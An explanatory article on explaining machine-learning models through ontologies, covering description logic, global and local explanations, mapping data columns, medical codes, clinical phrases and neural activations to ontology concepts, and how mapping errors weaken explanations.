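# Explaining machine-learning models with ontologies: whole-model and single-prediction explanations, and how concepts are mapped to input features

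## What an ontology is and what it adds to an explanation

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations between them and the rules that hold among them. It is written in a logical language from which software can draw conclusions. Medicine and biology have large ontologies, such as SNOMED for clinical terms and the Gene Ontology for what genes do. Some researchers also use ontologies to explain the behaviour of trained machine-learning models whose workings are hard to follow, using the concepts of the domain instead of the column names and codes of the data file.

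A refused loan shows why an ontology can be useful in an explanation. Suppose a bank has trained a neural network on a table of past applications, with one row per applicant and one column per feature, meaning an input variable of the model. The network turns down a new applicant, Anna, and a standard explanation tool returns a list of features with weights: hasCreditHistory −0.41, isMarried −0.22, isSelfEmployed −0.08. (The numbers are invented; the features come from the loan example in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* by Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021.) Anna learns which features lowered her score, but not what counts as a credit history or whether the three features are related. A bank employee who wants to know if the model relies on personal characteristics has to guess from the column names.

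An ontology can supply the missing definitions and connections if someone has stated which concept each column represents. This correspondence is called the mapping, and every method that explains a model through an ontology requires one.

### The loan ontology, line by line

Confalonieri and colleagues print a short ontology for the loan domain. Its rules, or axioms, are these:

| Axiom | In words |
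|---|---|
| AbstractObject ⊑ Entity; PhysicalObject ⊑ Entity; Quality ⊑ Entity | Abstract objects, physical objects and qualities are all entities |
| Person ⊑ PhysicalObject | Every person is a physical object |
| Loan ⊑ AbstractObject | Every loan is an abstract object |
| Gender ⊑ Quality | Every gender is a quality |
| Male ⊑ Gender; Female ⊑ Gender | Male and female are genders |
| LoanApplicant ⊑ Person ⊓ ∃hasApplied.Loan | Every loan applicant is a person who has applied for at least one loan |

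Another axiom puts Entity under ⊤, the concept that covers everything. The capitalised names are concepts, which are classes of things. The name hasApplied stands for a role, which is a relation between two things, here a person and whatever the person has applied for. The sign ⊑ expresses subsumption, which means that every instance of the concept on the left is also an instance of the more general concept on the right. The sign ⊓ means "and", and ∃hasApplied.Loan is the class of all things that have applied for at least one loan. Logicians call a concept built from simpler ones this way a class expression.

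The TBox (terminological box) contains general rules about concepts, and the ABox (assertional box) contains facts about particular things, called individuals. The published loan example has no ABox, but one for two imaginary applicants could contain LoanApplicant(anna) for the first and Person(ben), Loan(loan7) and hasApplied(ben, loan7) for the second.

A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from an ontology. From LoanApplicant(anna) and the last axiom in the table, it derives that Anna is a person and that she has applied for some loan. Since every loan is an abstract object, it also derives that she has applied for some abstract object, a fact that nobody wrote down. The ABox does not name Anna's loan, so an ordinary database search for people linked to a loan record would return only Ben, whereas a reasoner returns both Anna and Ben. The search is a conjunctive query, a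 request for all individuals that satisfy every condition in a list of concept and role conditions. Anna and Ben are its certain answers, the individuals that satisfy it in every situation compatible with the rules and the known facts.

The reasoner does not infer that Ben is a LoanApplicant, though most readers would, since he is a person who has applied for a loan. The axiom lists what is true of all loan applicants but does not state that anyone who meets the description is one. To allow that inference, the ontology's builder has to write an equivalence (≡) instead of an inclusion (⊑). This choice is easy to overlook, and it determines which individuals an explanation in terms of LoanApplicant will cover.

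These inferences are defined in terms of interpretations. An interpretation consists of a non-empty set and an assignment that gives each individual name an element of the set, each concept name a subset of it, and each role name a set of pairs of its elements. The interpretation satisfies C ⊑ D when the subset for C lies inside the subset for D. If it satisfies every axiom and every fact, it is a model of the ontology, in a logical sense unrelated to machine-learning models. A reasoner checks whether D subsumes C, which means that C ⊑ D holds in every model of the ontology.

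Most ontologies of this kind use a description logic, one of a family of logics designed to keep reasoning practicable. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) explain in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* that description logics also give the Web Ontology Language, OWL, its semantics. These logics differ in the connectives they allow. The loan ontology uses EL, which has only "and" and "at least one". Reasoning in EL takes time polynomial in the size of the ontology, and many biomedical ontologies use it. But EL has no "or" or "not", so nothing in the loan ontology excludes a thing that is both a person and a loan. Nor can EL build the class of applicants *without* a credit history, which is the class needed for Anna. The builder has to introduce that class as a named concept and assign its members by hand, or move to a richer logic. Richer logics can express more of what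 people mean, but Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn that reasoning in them often becomes incomplete or too slow.

### Explaining a whole model and explaining one decision

A model is treated as a black box when the explainer uses only its inputs and outputs. The term describes the method of explanation more than the model. A bank may be able to read every weight in its network, but a method that only submits applications and records the answers still treats the network as a black box. One common approach is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original, and then to examine the surrogate. Confalonieri and colleagues use a decision tree, in which each internal node contains a question about an applicant and each leaf contains a prediction.

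How good the imitation is, one measures by its fidelity:

fidelity = (cases on which surrogate and original give the same output) / (all cases tested)

Accuracy is different because it compares outputs with the truth. In Confalonieri and colleagues' loan experiment, the neural network classified about 86% of the test applications correctly, and the trees extracted from it matched the network's classification in about 93% of cases on average. In the remaining cases, roughly 7%, a reason taken from the tree would justify a decision that the network didn't make.

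A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, or over a whole output class such as "refused". Developers use it to look for faults and bias before release, and auditors or regulators use it to check which kinds of information the model relies on. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output on one input, and is needed by the loan applicant or the loan officer who has to explain the decision to them. Confalonieri and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Many readers interpret this as a right to an explanation.

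Questions from the same researchers' user study show how the two needs differ. One was whether a man's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan. Another was whether a man with three children, whom the model refuses, could do anything to become eligible. Participants answered both kinds using a decision tree of the whole model. The path from the tree's root to a leaf gives the reason for one applicant's result, so a global surrogate can also provide local explanations, within the limits of its fidelity to the model.

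A reason that is correct for one applicant may not hold for the whole model. Suppose the bank's model follows two rules. An applicant with a credit history gets the loan unless the amount exceeds five times their yearly income. An applicant without a credit history gets the loan only if married. Out of 1,000 applicants, 850 have a credit history. Anna has none and is single, so the model refuses her. "Because she is single" is a correct local explanation, since the model would have granted the loan to an otherwise identical married applicant. But it is false as a description of the whole model, because marital status makes no difference for the 850 applicants with a credit history, and many single people among them get loans.

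A global summary can also mislead. An auditor who ranks features by their average effect over all applicants will probably find marital status low on the list, because it can change the outcome for at most 150 people. But for those 150, it is the only feature that counts. An auditor looking for unlawful discrimination needs this finding, and the ranking makes it easy to miss.

An ontology gives both kinds of explanation the same vocabulary, though it does not close the gap between them. If the columns isMarried and Gender map to concepts under a common parent, say PersonalQuality, the auditor can ask about the effect of any personal quality without knowing how the bank named its columns. If the ontology has a concept for applicants without a credit history, the auditor can ask about that group separately and see the effect of marriage there.

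### What the domain concepts contribute

Confalonieri and Guizzardi's survey identifies three roles for ontologies in explanation. In the role they call common-sense reasoning, the ontology supplements an explanation with domain knowledge that the model's inputs do not contain. The loan trees are an example of this role. Confalonieri and colleagues changed an existing algorithm to prefer features with more general concepts, hypothesizing that people find these easier to understand.

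In the role of knowledge refinement and complexity management, an ontology adjusts how detailed an explanation is. Confalonieri and Guizzardi give the example of a model that predicts an 89% probability of a heart attack for one patient. The doctor's explanation lists the main reasons as chest pain of the type "asymptomatic" and an upsloping peak segment, a property of the patient's heart trace. The ontology defines HighBloodPressure as the combination of Asymptomatic and Upsloping, and it links ranges of probability to words such as "low". The patient's version uses these general terms instead of the specific ones, giving high blood pressure as the reason for the high risk.

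This example demonstrates the mechanism but is medically wrong, because doctors establish high blood pressure by measuring it, and the two findings do not add up to it. In a working system, such a definition would do harm, because the system would reason correctly from a false axiom and tell the patient about a condition he or she may not have. More general concepts make an explanation shorter and friendlier, but whether it stays true depends on the people who wrote the ontology.

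The remaining role is reference modelling, which uses an ontology as a shared description of explanation systems themselves, so that builders can agree on requirements and reuse components. The loan ontology has a different subject, and the confusion between the two is discussed separately below.

*On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, a later version of Confalonieri and Guizzardi's survey, gives a main difficulty for each role. For reference modelling, the research community has to agree on what such a model should contain and in how much detail. For refinement, existing techniques for managing large ontologies have to be adapted to explanation. For common-sense reasoning, the data have to be mapped to the concepts. The 2023 paper describes two ways to get this mapping. A builder can write an ontology for each data set and application, which fits the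 problem closely but takes time that many projects do not have. Or the builder can match sets of features to an existing general resource such as DBpedia, a large body of structured facts drawn from Wikipedia, but this still needs human supervision and manual correction. Confalonieri and Guizzardi know of no blueprint for the work.

A gap in the mapping can make an explanation misleading, as in the loan trees. The ontology that Confalonieri and colleagues used had no concepts for credit history or education, so the algorithm left both features out of the tree it built with the ontology. That tree may still imitate the network well, and a reader may find it clearer. But the reader could wrongly conclude from it that the network ignores credit history.

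A formal vocabulary is also of limited help to a lay reader. For example, Anna gains nothing from learning that she is a PhysicalObject. Confalonieri and Guizzardi acknowledge that being symbolic is not enough to make an ontology or a decision tree understandable, so both may need explanations of their own. They suggest a technique they call ontological unpacking, which makes explicit the things in the world that make a statement in the ontology true.

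### An ontology of loans and an ontology of explanations

The phrase "ontology for explainable AI" has two meanings in the literature. One is a domain ontology, which describes a subject such as loans, hearts or genes and supplies the terms for explaining a case. The other is an ontology that describes explanations themselves. The best-known example of the second kind, *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020), is meant to help designers of AI systems decide what kinds of explanation to offer to which users.

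*Explanation Ontology* defines concepts including Explanation, User, Question, Situation, System Recommendation, AI Task and AI Method. It places nine types from the research literature under Explanation, including case-based explanations, which point to similar earlier cases, and contextual explanations, which add information beyond the explicit inputs and output. Each type has sufficiency conditions written in OWL. For instance, an explanation counts as contextual if it is based on a system recommendation and on contextual knowledge about either the user's situation or the object of the decision, such as the patient. A designer describes an explanation in these terms, and a reasoner then assigns it to the types whose conditions it meets. A longer paper with the same main title extends the scheme to fifteen types and tests it on five use cases in finance, food and healthcare.

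The two ontologies describe Anna's case differently. With a domain ontology, we can say that the model refused her because she is an applicant without a credit history. With the Explanation Ontology, we can say that this sentence is an explanation, that it answers the question "Why was I refused?", that it is based on the recommendation "refuse", and that a certain AI method produced the recommendation. The second description is useful for planning and record-keeping, but it contains no information about how the bank's model treats credit histories. A designer can use both ontologies. *Explanation Ontology* suggests doing so by placing domain concepts under its general ones, so that in a food application "ingredient" becomes a kind of "object characteristic". Explaining a model in domain terms still depends on the domain ontology and its mapping to the features.

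### How much research there is

For a long time there was little work of this kind. *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (Ghidalia, Bertaux and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 128 articles that combined at least one ontology with at least one machine-learning technique, selected from 443 found by searching three scientific databases in May 2021 and February 2022. Most used machine learning to build or improve ontologies, or used ontologies to improve the learning. Only two used an ontology to explain a model. The paper by Confalonieri and colleagues on decision trees for loan and heart data gives a global explanation. The other paper presents Doctor XAI, a method that gives local explanations of predictions made from patients' diagnosis histories.

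Ghidalia and colleagues ended their search in early 2022, and their count of two is probably too low even for that time, because they required the word "ontology" and left out "knowledge graph" and "taxonomy", under which similar work appears. Only 37% of the 128 articles described reasoning with rules other than subsumption. In their judgement, the majority treated ontologies as improved taxonomies, using the hierarchy of more and less general concepts but not the rest of the logic. Most of the articles therefore did not use the kind of inference that found Anna's unnamed loan.

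The literature has grown since, although no later review repeats the same count. *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, a review by Maddalena, Baião and colleagues published in March 2026, started from 440 database records for 2018 to 2025 and ended with 31 articles, mostly on biomedical subjects. Its selection rules excluded conference papers, and some of the 31 articles cover ontologies or explanation only lightly. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers symbolic explanation for neural networks in general, including ontologies. It included 273 studies and found that activity increased after 2020. Both reviews report that researchers have seldom tested with people whether such explanations help.

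## Mapping concepts to table columns, codes and words

Some model inputs, such as a column of ages, a diagnosis code or the word "fever", already mean something to people. A developer can link such inputs to an ontology by pairing one column with one concept, using codes that are already entries in an ontology, matching phrases in a text to concepts, or writing a formula over several features that picks out the members of a concept.

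### One column, one concept

The simplest mapping is a list that pairs columns with concepts. The builder reads a column's name, its documentation and some of its values, and chooses a concept such as Gender. This is manageable for one bank's loan table, but thousands of tables require a program. Researchers call the program's task column type annotation.

In *Evaluating Knowledge Generation and Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Column Type Annotation*, Korini and Bizer (2025) give the example of a recipe table. One column contains "Asparagus and Arugula Salad", the next "GlutenFreeDiet" and the last "PT30M", a standard way of writing thirty minutes. The correct labels are RecipeName, RestrictedDiet and Duration. They give a language model the list of permitted labels and the first five rows of the table, and the model returns one label per column. They replace the column names with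 "Column 1", "Column 2" and so on, because real tables often lack useful names.

A column's type may not be enough to interpret it. In a table of films, a column of type Person could list the directors or the actors. *Interpretable Column Annotation with LLM-Symbolized Decision Process Materialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also covers column property annotation, which assigns a relation to an ordered pair of columns, such as "has director" from the film column to the person column. In ontology terms, the column's type is a concept and the relation is a role.

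Column names in scientific tables are often abbreviated. *Columbo* (2025) uses a language model to expand them. Its developers used it to help the staff of EDI, a collection of environmental data, assign ontology concepts to 36,000 columns. Columbo expands the names, a matching program proposes concepts, and people confirm, reject or change each proposal. This approach fails on some abbreviations. In the table name "2006_JD_SnowShrub", for instance, JD stands for the person who uploaded the data.

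### Codes that are already ontology entries

In medical data, the values are often already concepts. A doctor or clerk records a visit by choosing a code from SNOMED CT or ICD, the International Classification of Diseases. That choice links the record to a concept, so a program only has to look up the code to find the concept and everything above it in the hierarchy. For example, a patient with a staghorn calculus, a large branching kidney stone, also counts as having the broader condition, kidney stone. Doctor XAI, the local method mentioned earlier, relies on the ICD-9 hierarchy.

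Local codes need translating first, as *Kineret* describes for Israel's largest hospital network. The standard vocabularies leave out the Israeli health ministry's extension of the ICD-9 codes, individual hospitals can change their lists, and some descriptions are in Hebrew. A language-based program matched about 85% of the terms with an accuracy above 0.9, and specialists mapped the rest by hand.

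Laboratory test names are particularly irregular. Cronin, Wiper and colleagues (2026), in *ArcMAP*, found that 99.8% of the test names in records from five British hospitals occurred at only one hospital. "Haemoglobin hb", "fbc blocked zfbc hb" and "full blood count hs xhcb xchc" all refer to the concentration of haemoglobin in blood. Their tool turns each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of the standard concepts. It then shows the five closest concepts to a health informatician, who picks one, searches for another or marks the name as irrelevant.

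### Phrases in a text

If a model reads doctors' notes, its features are words, and connecting them to concepts is called entity linking. The input is a note. The output is a list of links, each with the position of a phrase in the note and the concept it refers to. Songsiritat (2026), in *SNO-PI*, describes a system that links hospital discharge summaries to SNOMED CT in these steps:

1. Find phrases that may refer to a concept. SNO-PI looks for exact SNOMED CT terms and for phrases that annotators marked in the training notes, and adds the phrases that a trained tagging model picks out.
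2. For each phrase, retrieve ten candidate concepts whose names or synonyms have similar embeddings.
3. Score the ten candidates and a "none" option, taking the surrounding text into account.
4. Keep the best candidate if it beats "none" and has a probability of at least 0.5. Where phrases overlap, keep the more confident link.

Six clinicians annotated 272 summaries with about 75,000 labels. These labels cover 6,595 of roughly 219,000 eligible concepts, or 3%. For the rest, SNO-PI relies on names, synonyms and the hierarchy, which it also uses to train the models that score the candidates.

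The annotation rules affect what a link means. In this corpus, a negated finding and a relative's illness both link to the plain concept, so "no vomiting" links to Vomiting. If a model correctly lowers a patient's risk after reading "no vomiting", an explanation built directly on the links would give vomiting as the reason. To prevent this, the builder has to add a step that detects negation and identifies whose condition the note describes. The links can also omit a result. "Hgb" links to the procedure of measuring haemoglobin, so an explanation that mentions it shows only that someone measured haemoglobin, not that the level was low.

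### A formula over several features

Many useful concepts have no column, code or phrase of their own. A bank's table may have no column for students, for example, but a combination of other columns may identify them. Ontology-based data management provides a way to specify such combinations. It was originally a method for querying a database through an ontology, using a mapping between the two. *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm* (Papi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to machine-learning classifiers. *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models* (Papi, a 2025 conference paper that appeared in 2026) sets out a broader research plan.

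The *data layer* consists of a set Δ of instances, such as loan applicants, and a set of attributes. Each attribute is a function from instances to values, so a₁(anna) is the value of Anna's first feature. Attributes can appear in formulas with addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or", as in

(a₁(x) + a₂(x) ≤ 3) ∨ (a₃(x) = 1).

The *ontology layer* contains the general rules and, in the broader plan, known facts about individuals. A *mapping assertion* is a pair ⟨φ(x), ψ(x)⟩, where φ is a formula over the attributes and ψ is a formula in the ontology's vocabulary. Papi's example is

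⟨a₁(x) + a₂(x) ≤ 3, Student(x)⟩.

The simpler mappings are special cases. For example, we can write a code lookup as ⟨code(x) = c, D(x)⟩, where D is the disease concept for code c.

A mapping assertion can have a sound or an exact reading:

- **Sound:** for every instance d, if φ(d) is true, then ψ(d) is true. Whoever satisfies the formula is a student.
- **Exact:** for every instance d, φ(d) is true if and only if ψ(d) is true. Whoever satisfies the formula is a student, and nobody else is.

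The 2024 paper uses the sound reading, and Papi proposes studying both. To see the difference, let a₁ be the number of years since a person left school and a₂ the number of years they have worked full time. (Papi does not give the attributes a meaning.) Here are four invented people:

| Person | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ | Sound reading | Exact reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 1 | student | student |
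| Dan | 2 | 1 | 3 | student | student |
| Ewa | 3 | 2 | 5 | undetermined | not a student |
| Femi | 15 | 12 | 27 | undetermined | not a student |

Under the exact reading, the set of students is {Carla, Dan}. Under the sound reading, there are four possible sets, since Ewa and Femi may each be a student or not. A query for students has the same certain answers, Carla and Dan, under both readings. But a query for people who are *not* students returns Ewa and Femi under the exact reading and nobody under the sound one. If a model refuses Ewa a student account, we can give "because she is not a student" as a reason only under the exact reading.

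The exact reading is also easier to contradict. Suppose Femi has gone back to university, and someone adds the fact Student(femi) to the ontology. Under the sound reading, there are now three certain students, but under the exact reading, the fact contradicts the mapping. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the reasoner's answers become worthless. The exact reading is therefore safe only where the formula defines the concept, for instance if the bank counts someone as a student exactly when they meet the condition. Even the sound reading can be false, since the mapping would make Dan a student even if he were an apprentice.

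Papi and colleagues also give an example with films. A classifier recommends a film if the average of its public and critic ratings is at least 5 and its cast is not famous. One mapping assertion links a public rating of 10 to PubliclyAcclaimed, another links a critic rating of 10 to CriticallyAcclaimed, and a third links a low budget together with an unknown cast to BMovie. Under the ontology's rules, every PubliclyAcclaimed or CriticallyAcclaimed film is a CultMovie. A low-budget film with an unknown cast and two ratings of 10 is therefore both a CultMovie and a BMovie, and these concepts can serve as a sufficient reason for the recommendation, a type of explanation discussed in a later section.

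Their technical results hold only if each attribute has finitely many possible values and the ontology is in DL-Lite_R, a simple description logic, and contains no facts about individuals. The right-hand side of each assertion must also be either a single concept or the condition that a role has some value. Papi considers constants necessary for meaningful domain knowledge and is working on an extension that allows them.

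Papi also suggests putting a whole classifier on the left-hand side of an assertion. Many simple classifiers test whether a weighted sum w₁a₁(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x) is at least 0, and the formula language can express this test. Suppose a bank has one classifier for students and another for pensioners, and under its ontology no one can be both. A reasoner could then look for applicants whom both classifiers accept, which would reveal a conflict between them. This is a proposal without measured results.

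### Where mappings go wrong

Sometimes the ontology has no concept for a feature. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* describes converting study data to the OMOP common data model, a standard format for patient records with its own vocabularies. The team found standard concepts for about 90% of the variables, but not for many questionnaire items and locally defined symptom measures. It created custom concepts for these and left out variables that it could not map meaningfully. A custom concept keeps the feature in the explanation, but no general concept will cover it unless someone also places it in the hierarchy. If the feature is left out, a reader may think that the model ignores it, as with the loan trees. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* describes a more thorough remedy, a tool that helps experts at South Korean hospitals compose new SNOMED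 CT concepts from existing ones.

A feature may also fit several concepts. Cronin and colleagues describe a test named "Clotting screen, blood_Prothrombin time and INR, blood", which could refer to the prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot), the INR (a standardized ratio calculated from that time) or a panel of tests. Their program suggested prothrombin time, but the informatician chose the INR after looking at the values, the units and the hospital's other clotting tests. Nobody could tell which ratio "RATIO_600_61" was without asking the hospital.

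To map a numeric feature to a concept such as "large", the builder has to choose a cut-off, and the model may use a different one. The invented bank's model, for example, refuses applicants with a credit history if they ask for more than five times their yearly income. If the builder maps every amount above 50,000 to LargeLoan, readers will understand the concept, but it will correspond to nothing in the model. The model refuses an applicant who earns 8,000 and asks for 45,000, which is below the LargeLoan cut-off, but grants a LargeLoan of 60,000 to someone who earns 20,000. A mapping assertion over both columns, amount(x) > 5 · income(x), would capture the actual rule.

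The film example has a similar gap. The classifier recommends a low-budget film with unknown actors and ratings of 9.9 from both critics and the public, but the mapping does not count it as acclaimed. The only concept that certainly applies to the film is BMovie, which also covers badly rated films that the classifier rejects, so the ontology has no concept that distinguishes it from them.

Another weakness of diagnosis codes comes from why people record them. Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa (2026) mention in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* that the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, a research database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, are billed diagnoses. A billing code records what the hospital charged for. A patient may have a code for a suspected illness that tests later ruled out, or lack one for a chronic illness that did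 not affect the bill. An explanation such as "because the patient has diabetes" is therefore stronger than the data support. A builder can avoid this by mapping the code to a concept like BilledForDiabetes. The exact reading would be especially risky here, because it treats a missing code as proof that the patient does not have the illness.

Ontologies also change. SNOMED CT's publishers regularly add and retire concepts, so a mapping made for one release may contain codes that are inactive in the next. Songsiritat could not obtain the release that the benchmark prescribed and used an Australian one, in which 100 of the training concepts were inactive. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could produce SNOMED CT codes from memory and found that 3% to 5% of the distinct codes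 were out of date. The models also produced codes from national and company extensions, such as those of Britain's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente in the United States. If a code is missing from the release that the reasoner uses, it has no parents there, so the reasoner cannot use it to place the patient under any more general concept.

### How accurate automatic mapping is

Most studies of column annotation report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of proposed labels that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct labels that the program finds):

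F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If each column has one correct label and a program gives it exactly one, the F1 score over all columns is the share labelled correctly. Without further training, Korini and Bizer's best model, GPT-4o, scored 81%, 83% and 55% on three collections of tables. Having a model review and correct its own labels made the results worse in more than half of 36 tests. Training a model further on labelled columns raised its score by at least 6.3 points in seven of eight cases.

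Wang and colleagues found an even wider spread with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which scored between 37% and 80% on five datasets without examples. On one collection of tables, it scored 37% with 120 labels from DBpedia and 63% with 59 labels from Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web pages. The choice of ontology can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Wang and colleagues' own method, trained on labelled columns, scored 82% to 96%. It arranges the labels in a tree and chooses each branch using human-readable tests. For a column of product web addresses, it chose the branch Contact with probability 0.76 and then the label URL with probability 0.96, mainly because every cell looked like a web address. The method did less well on rare labels, averaging 89% over all columns but 79% when every label counted equally.

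These tests withhold the column names, so a builder with good documentation has an easier task. Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues gave language models the names and descriptions of 65 columns from MIMIC-IV and asked them to match the columns to fields in FHIR. FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records, not an ontology, but the matching task is much the same. GPT-4o got 81% right, under a generous rule that accepted a column if any of three proposed fields was correct. It averaged 12.6 errors, of which 11.8 were in the category for choosing the wrong final field, usually in the right part of the standard. Confusing the start of a hospital stay with its end is one such error.

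Cronin and colleagues' tool ranked the correct concept first for 37% of laboratory-test names before training on hospital data and 92% afterwards. It did so for 73.5% of names from a hospital left out of the training data. In ten half-hour sessions, an informatician using the tool mapped about 65 names per session, compared with 32 in a spreadsheet, but also skipped 532 names in total because they needed too much work. The researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

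Entity linking is harder still, because the program has to find the phrases as well. The benchmark that Songsiritat used scores each concept c by the overlap between G, the text positions that annotators marked for c, and P, the positions that the program marked:

overlap for c = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|.

The final score is the average over all concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one. In October 2026, SNO-PI led the benchmark with 0.539. Agreement between annotators was 0.85, which the organisers treat as the upper limit. In Songsiritat's own tests, the linking step gave the right concept for 86% of phrases whose concept occurred in the training notes and 69% of the others.

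General-purpose language models do much worse when they recall codes from memory. Born and colleagues marked the phrases in advance and asked three models for the SNOMED CT codes. GPT-5.2 gave the right code for 30% of the phrases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 39% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 45%. Between 14% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the US release. Short laboratory abbreviations such as MCV, the average volume of red blood cells, were the hardest. A simple program can remove most of the invented codes because they contain a wrong check digit, but it can't catch a real code for the wrong concept. When the models had to find the phrases themselves and choose among five real codes returned by a search, invented codes almost disappeared, but only 16% to 20% of the links were correct.

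Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to re-annotate the test notes. They acknowledge that this favours their system in the comparison. It may also make the language models' accuracy look lower than it is, though it does not affect the count of nonexistent codes.

### What mapping errors do to an explanation

None of these studies built explanations on its links, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of the effect. Suppose an explanation names three concepts, and each link is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Then all three are correct with probability p³:

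| Task | One link correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Columns to Schema.org, trained method, best result (Wang and colleagues) | 96% | 88% |
| Laboratory tests, known hospitals (Cronin and colleagues) | 92% | 77% |
| Hospital columns to FHIR, GPT-4o (Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues) | 81% | 52% |
| Laboratory tests, new hospital (Cronin and colleagues) | 73.5% | 40% |
| Marked phrases to SNOMED CT, Claude Opus 4.6 (Born and colleagues) | 45% | 9% |

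In practice, mapping errors are not independent. If a builder pairs the column isSelfEmployed with the concept Unemployed, every explanation that uses this column is wrong, but the error does not affect the others. Errors in text vary from note to note and are more common for some kinds of phrase, such as laboratory abbreviations.

Fidelity does not reveal these errors. If someone swaps the concepts for isMarried and isSelfEmployed after training a surrogate tree, the tree still makes the same predictions from the same columns, so its fidelity is unchanged. But its explanations now give marriage as the reason where the model used self-employment.

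Some mapping errors do little harm. If a program links "staghorn calculus" to the more general concept of a kidney stone, it gets no credit on the benchmark, as Songsiritat points out, but an explanation that mentions a kidney stone is still true. Linking a term to a concept that is too specific would add a detail that nobody recorded. *Ontology- and LLM-based Data Harmonization for Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2025) describes a project whose reviewers accepted a proposed disease term only if it was equivalent to the recorded outcome or more general. A more general term loses detail but remains correct under the sound reading.

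A bank employee can check a few dozen column pairs by hand before anyone sees an explanation, but people can check only some of the tens of thousands of links in clinical notes. The program's scores can help them choose which. In Cronin and colleagues' trial, the similarity between a test name and the proposed concept averaged 0.97 for correct proposals and 0.81 for wrong ones, so it makes sense to review low-scoring proposals first.

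## Mapping concepts to images, signals and units inside a network

A neural network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel in one colour. No single pixel corresponds to a concept such as Road or Window, and the same pixel position may show a road in one photograph and sky in the next. Sound recordings and heart traces present the same difficulty. Such inputs have no column names to pair with concepts, and there is no practical way to write a formula for a concept like "shows a road". The mapping therefore has to come from labelled examples, the network's internal activity or the network's design.

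### Annotating example inputs

People can look at the inputs and record which concepts each one shows. A cardiologist might mark part of a heart trace as Upsloping, and a listener might mark where a cough begins and ends in a recording. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, used photographs from ADE20K, a collection of pictures of scenes that comes with lists of the objects in them. They turned the lists into ontology facts as follows:

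1. Treat each photograph as an individual, such as p₁.
2. Find each object's concept in SUMO, a general ontology with about 25,000 terms, or add a new concept at a suitable place in the hierarchy.
3. Create an individual for each object and state its type, as in Road(road1).
4. Link the photograph to the object through the role contains, as in contains(p₁, road1).

A reasoner can then use the hierarchy as it would for a diagnosis code. In SUMO, every road is a transitway, so the reasoner can infer that p₁ also contains a transitway, though no annotator wrote that.

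Explanations can be wrong when annotators miss objects. Sarker and colleagues searched for a concept that separates market scenes from warehouses and workrooms, and got "contains a sentient agent". This fits the annotations, but one of the warehouse photographs shows a man driving a forklift who is not on its list of objects. An object detector can replace the annotators when there are too many inputs, but it can also miss objects. Even complete annotations describe only what a photograph shows, so one has to look inside the network to find out what it has detected.

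### Training a probe to read a concept

A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, in successive layers. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations for one input and predicts whether a given concept applies to that input. The simplest probe is a single extra unit:

p(x) = σ(w · a(x) + b).

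Here a(x) is the list of activations for input x, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and b without changing the network.

de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies Towards Explainable AI*, tested probes, which they call mapping networks, on simplified drawings of trains. They first trained three networks, each to recognise one type of train, and each reached an accuracy of about 99%. They also wrote an ontology of trains. Two of its axioms define type B (the sign ⊔ means "or"):

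- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain

A train with at least three wagons, or at least two long ones, is a LongTrain. A train with at least two wagons that carry shapes other than circles is a FreightTrain. An explanation for a drawing i₁ then takes four steps:

1. The network receives the drawing and outputs "type B".
2. The probes receive the network's activations. They find that LongTrain and FreightTrain apply and that PassengerTrain does not.
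3. A program adds LongTrain(i₁), FreightTrain(i₁) and ¬PassengerTrain(i₁) to the ABox, where ¬ means "not".
4. A reasoner derives TypeB(i₁) and returns a justification, which is a set of facts and axioms that entails the conclusion and would no longer entail it if any member were missing.

The justification here consists of LongTrain(i₁), FreightTrain(i₁) and the two axioms. In words, the train is of type B because it is long and carries freight.

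A probe serves the same purpose as the formula φ in a mapping assertion ⟨φ(x), ψ(x)⟩, but it is learned through training and is hard to interpret. Step 3 also treats a probe's negative output as a fact, as the exact reading does. A wrong output can therefore produce a contradiction, for example if the probes detect LongTrain and FreightTrain but another probe gives a negative output for LongFreightTrain. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest removing as few of the probes' outputs as necessary to restore consistency.

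Each probe was trained on 800 labelled drawings, and another 200 were used to choose between two designs. The four best probes for relevant concepts in each network were 94% to 99.5% accurate. These probes took about 10,500 activations as input, but a selection procedure reduced this number to 5% on average with similar accuracy. Four activations were enough to detect WarTrain, one of the two concepts that make up type A, with 99.3% accuracy.

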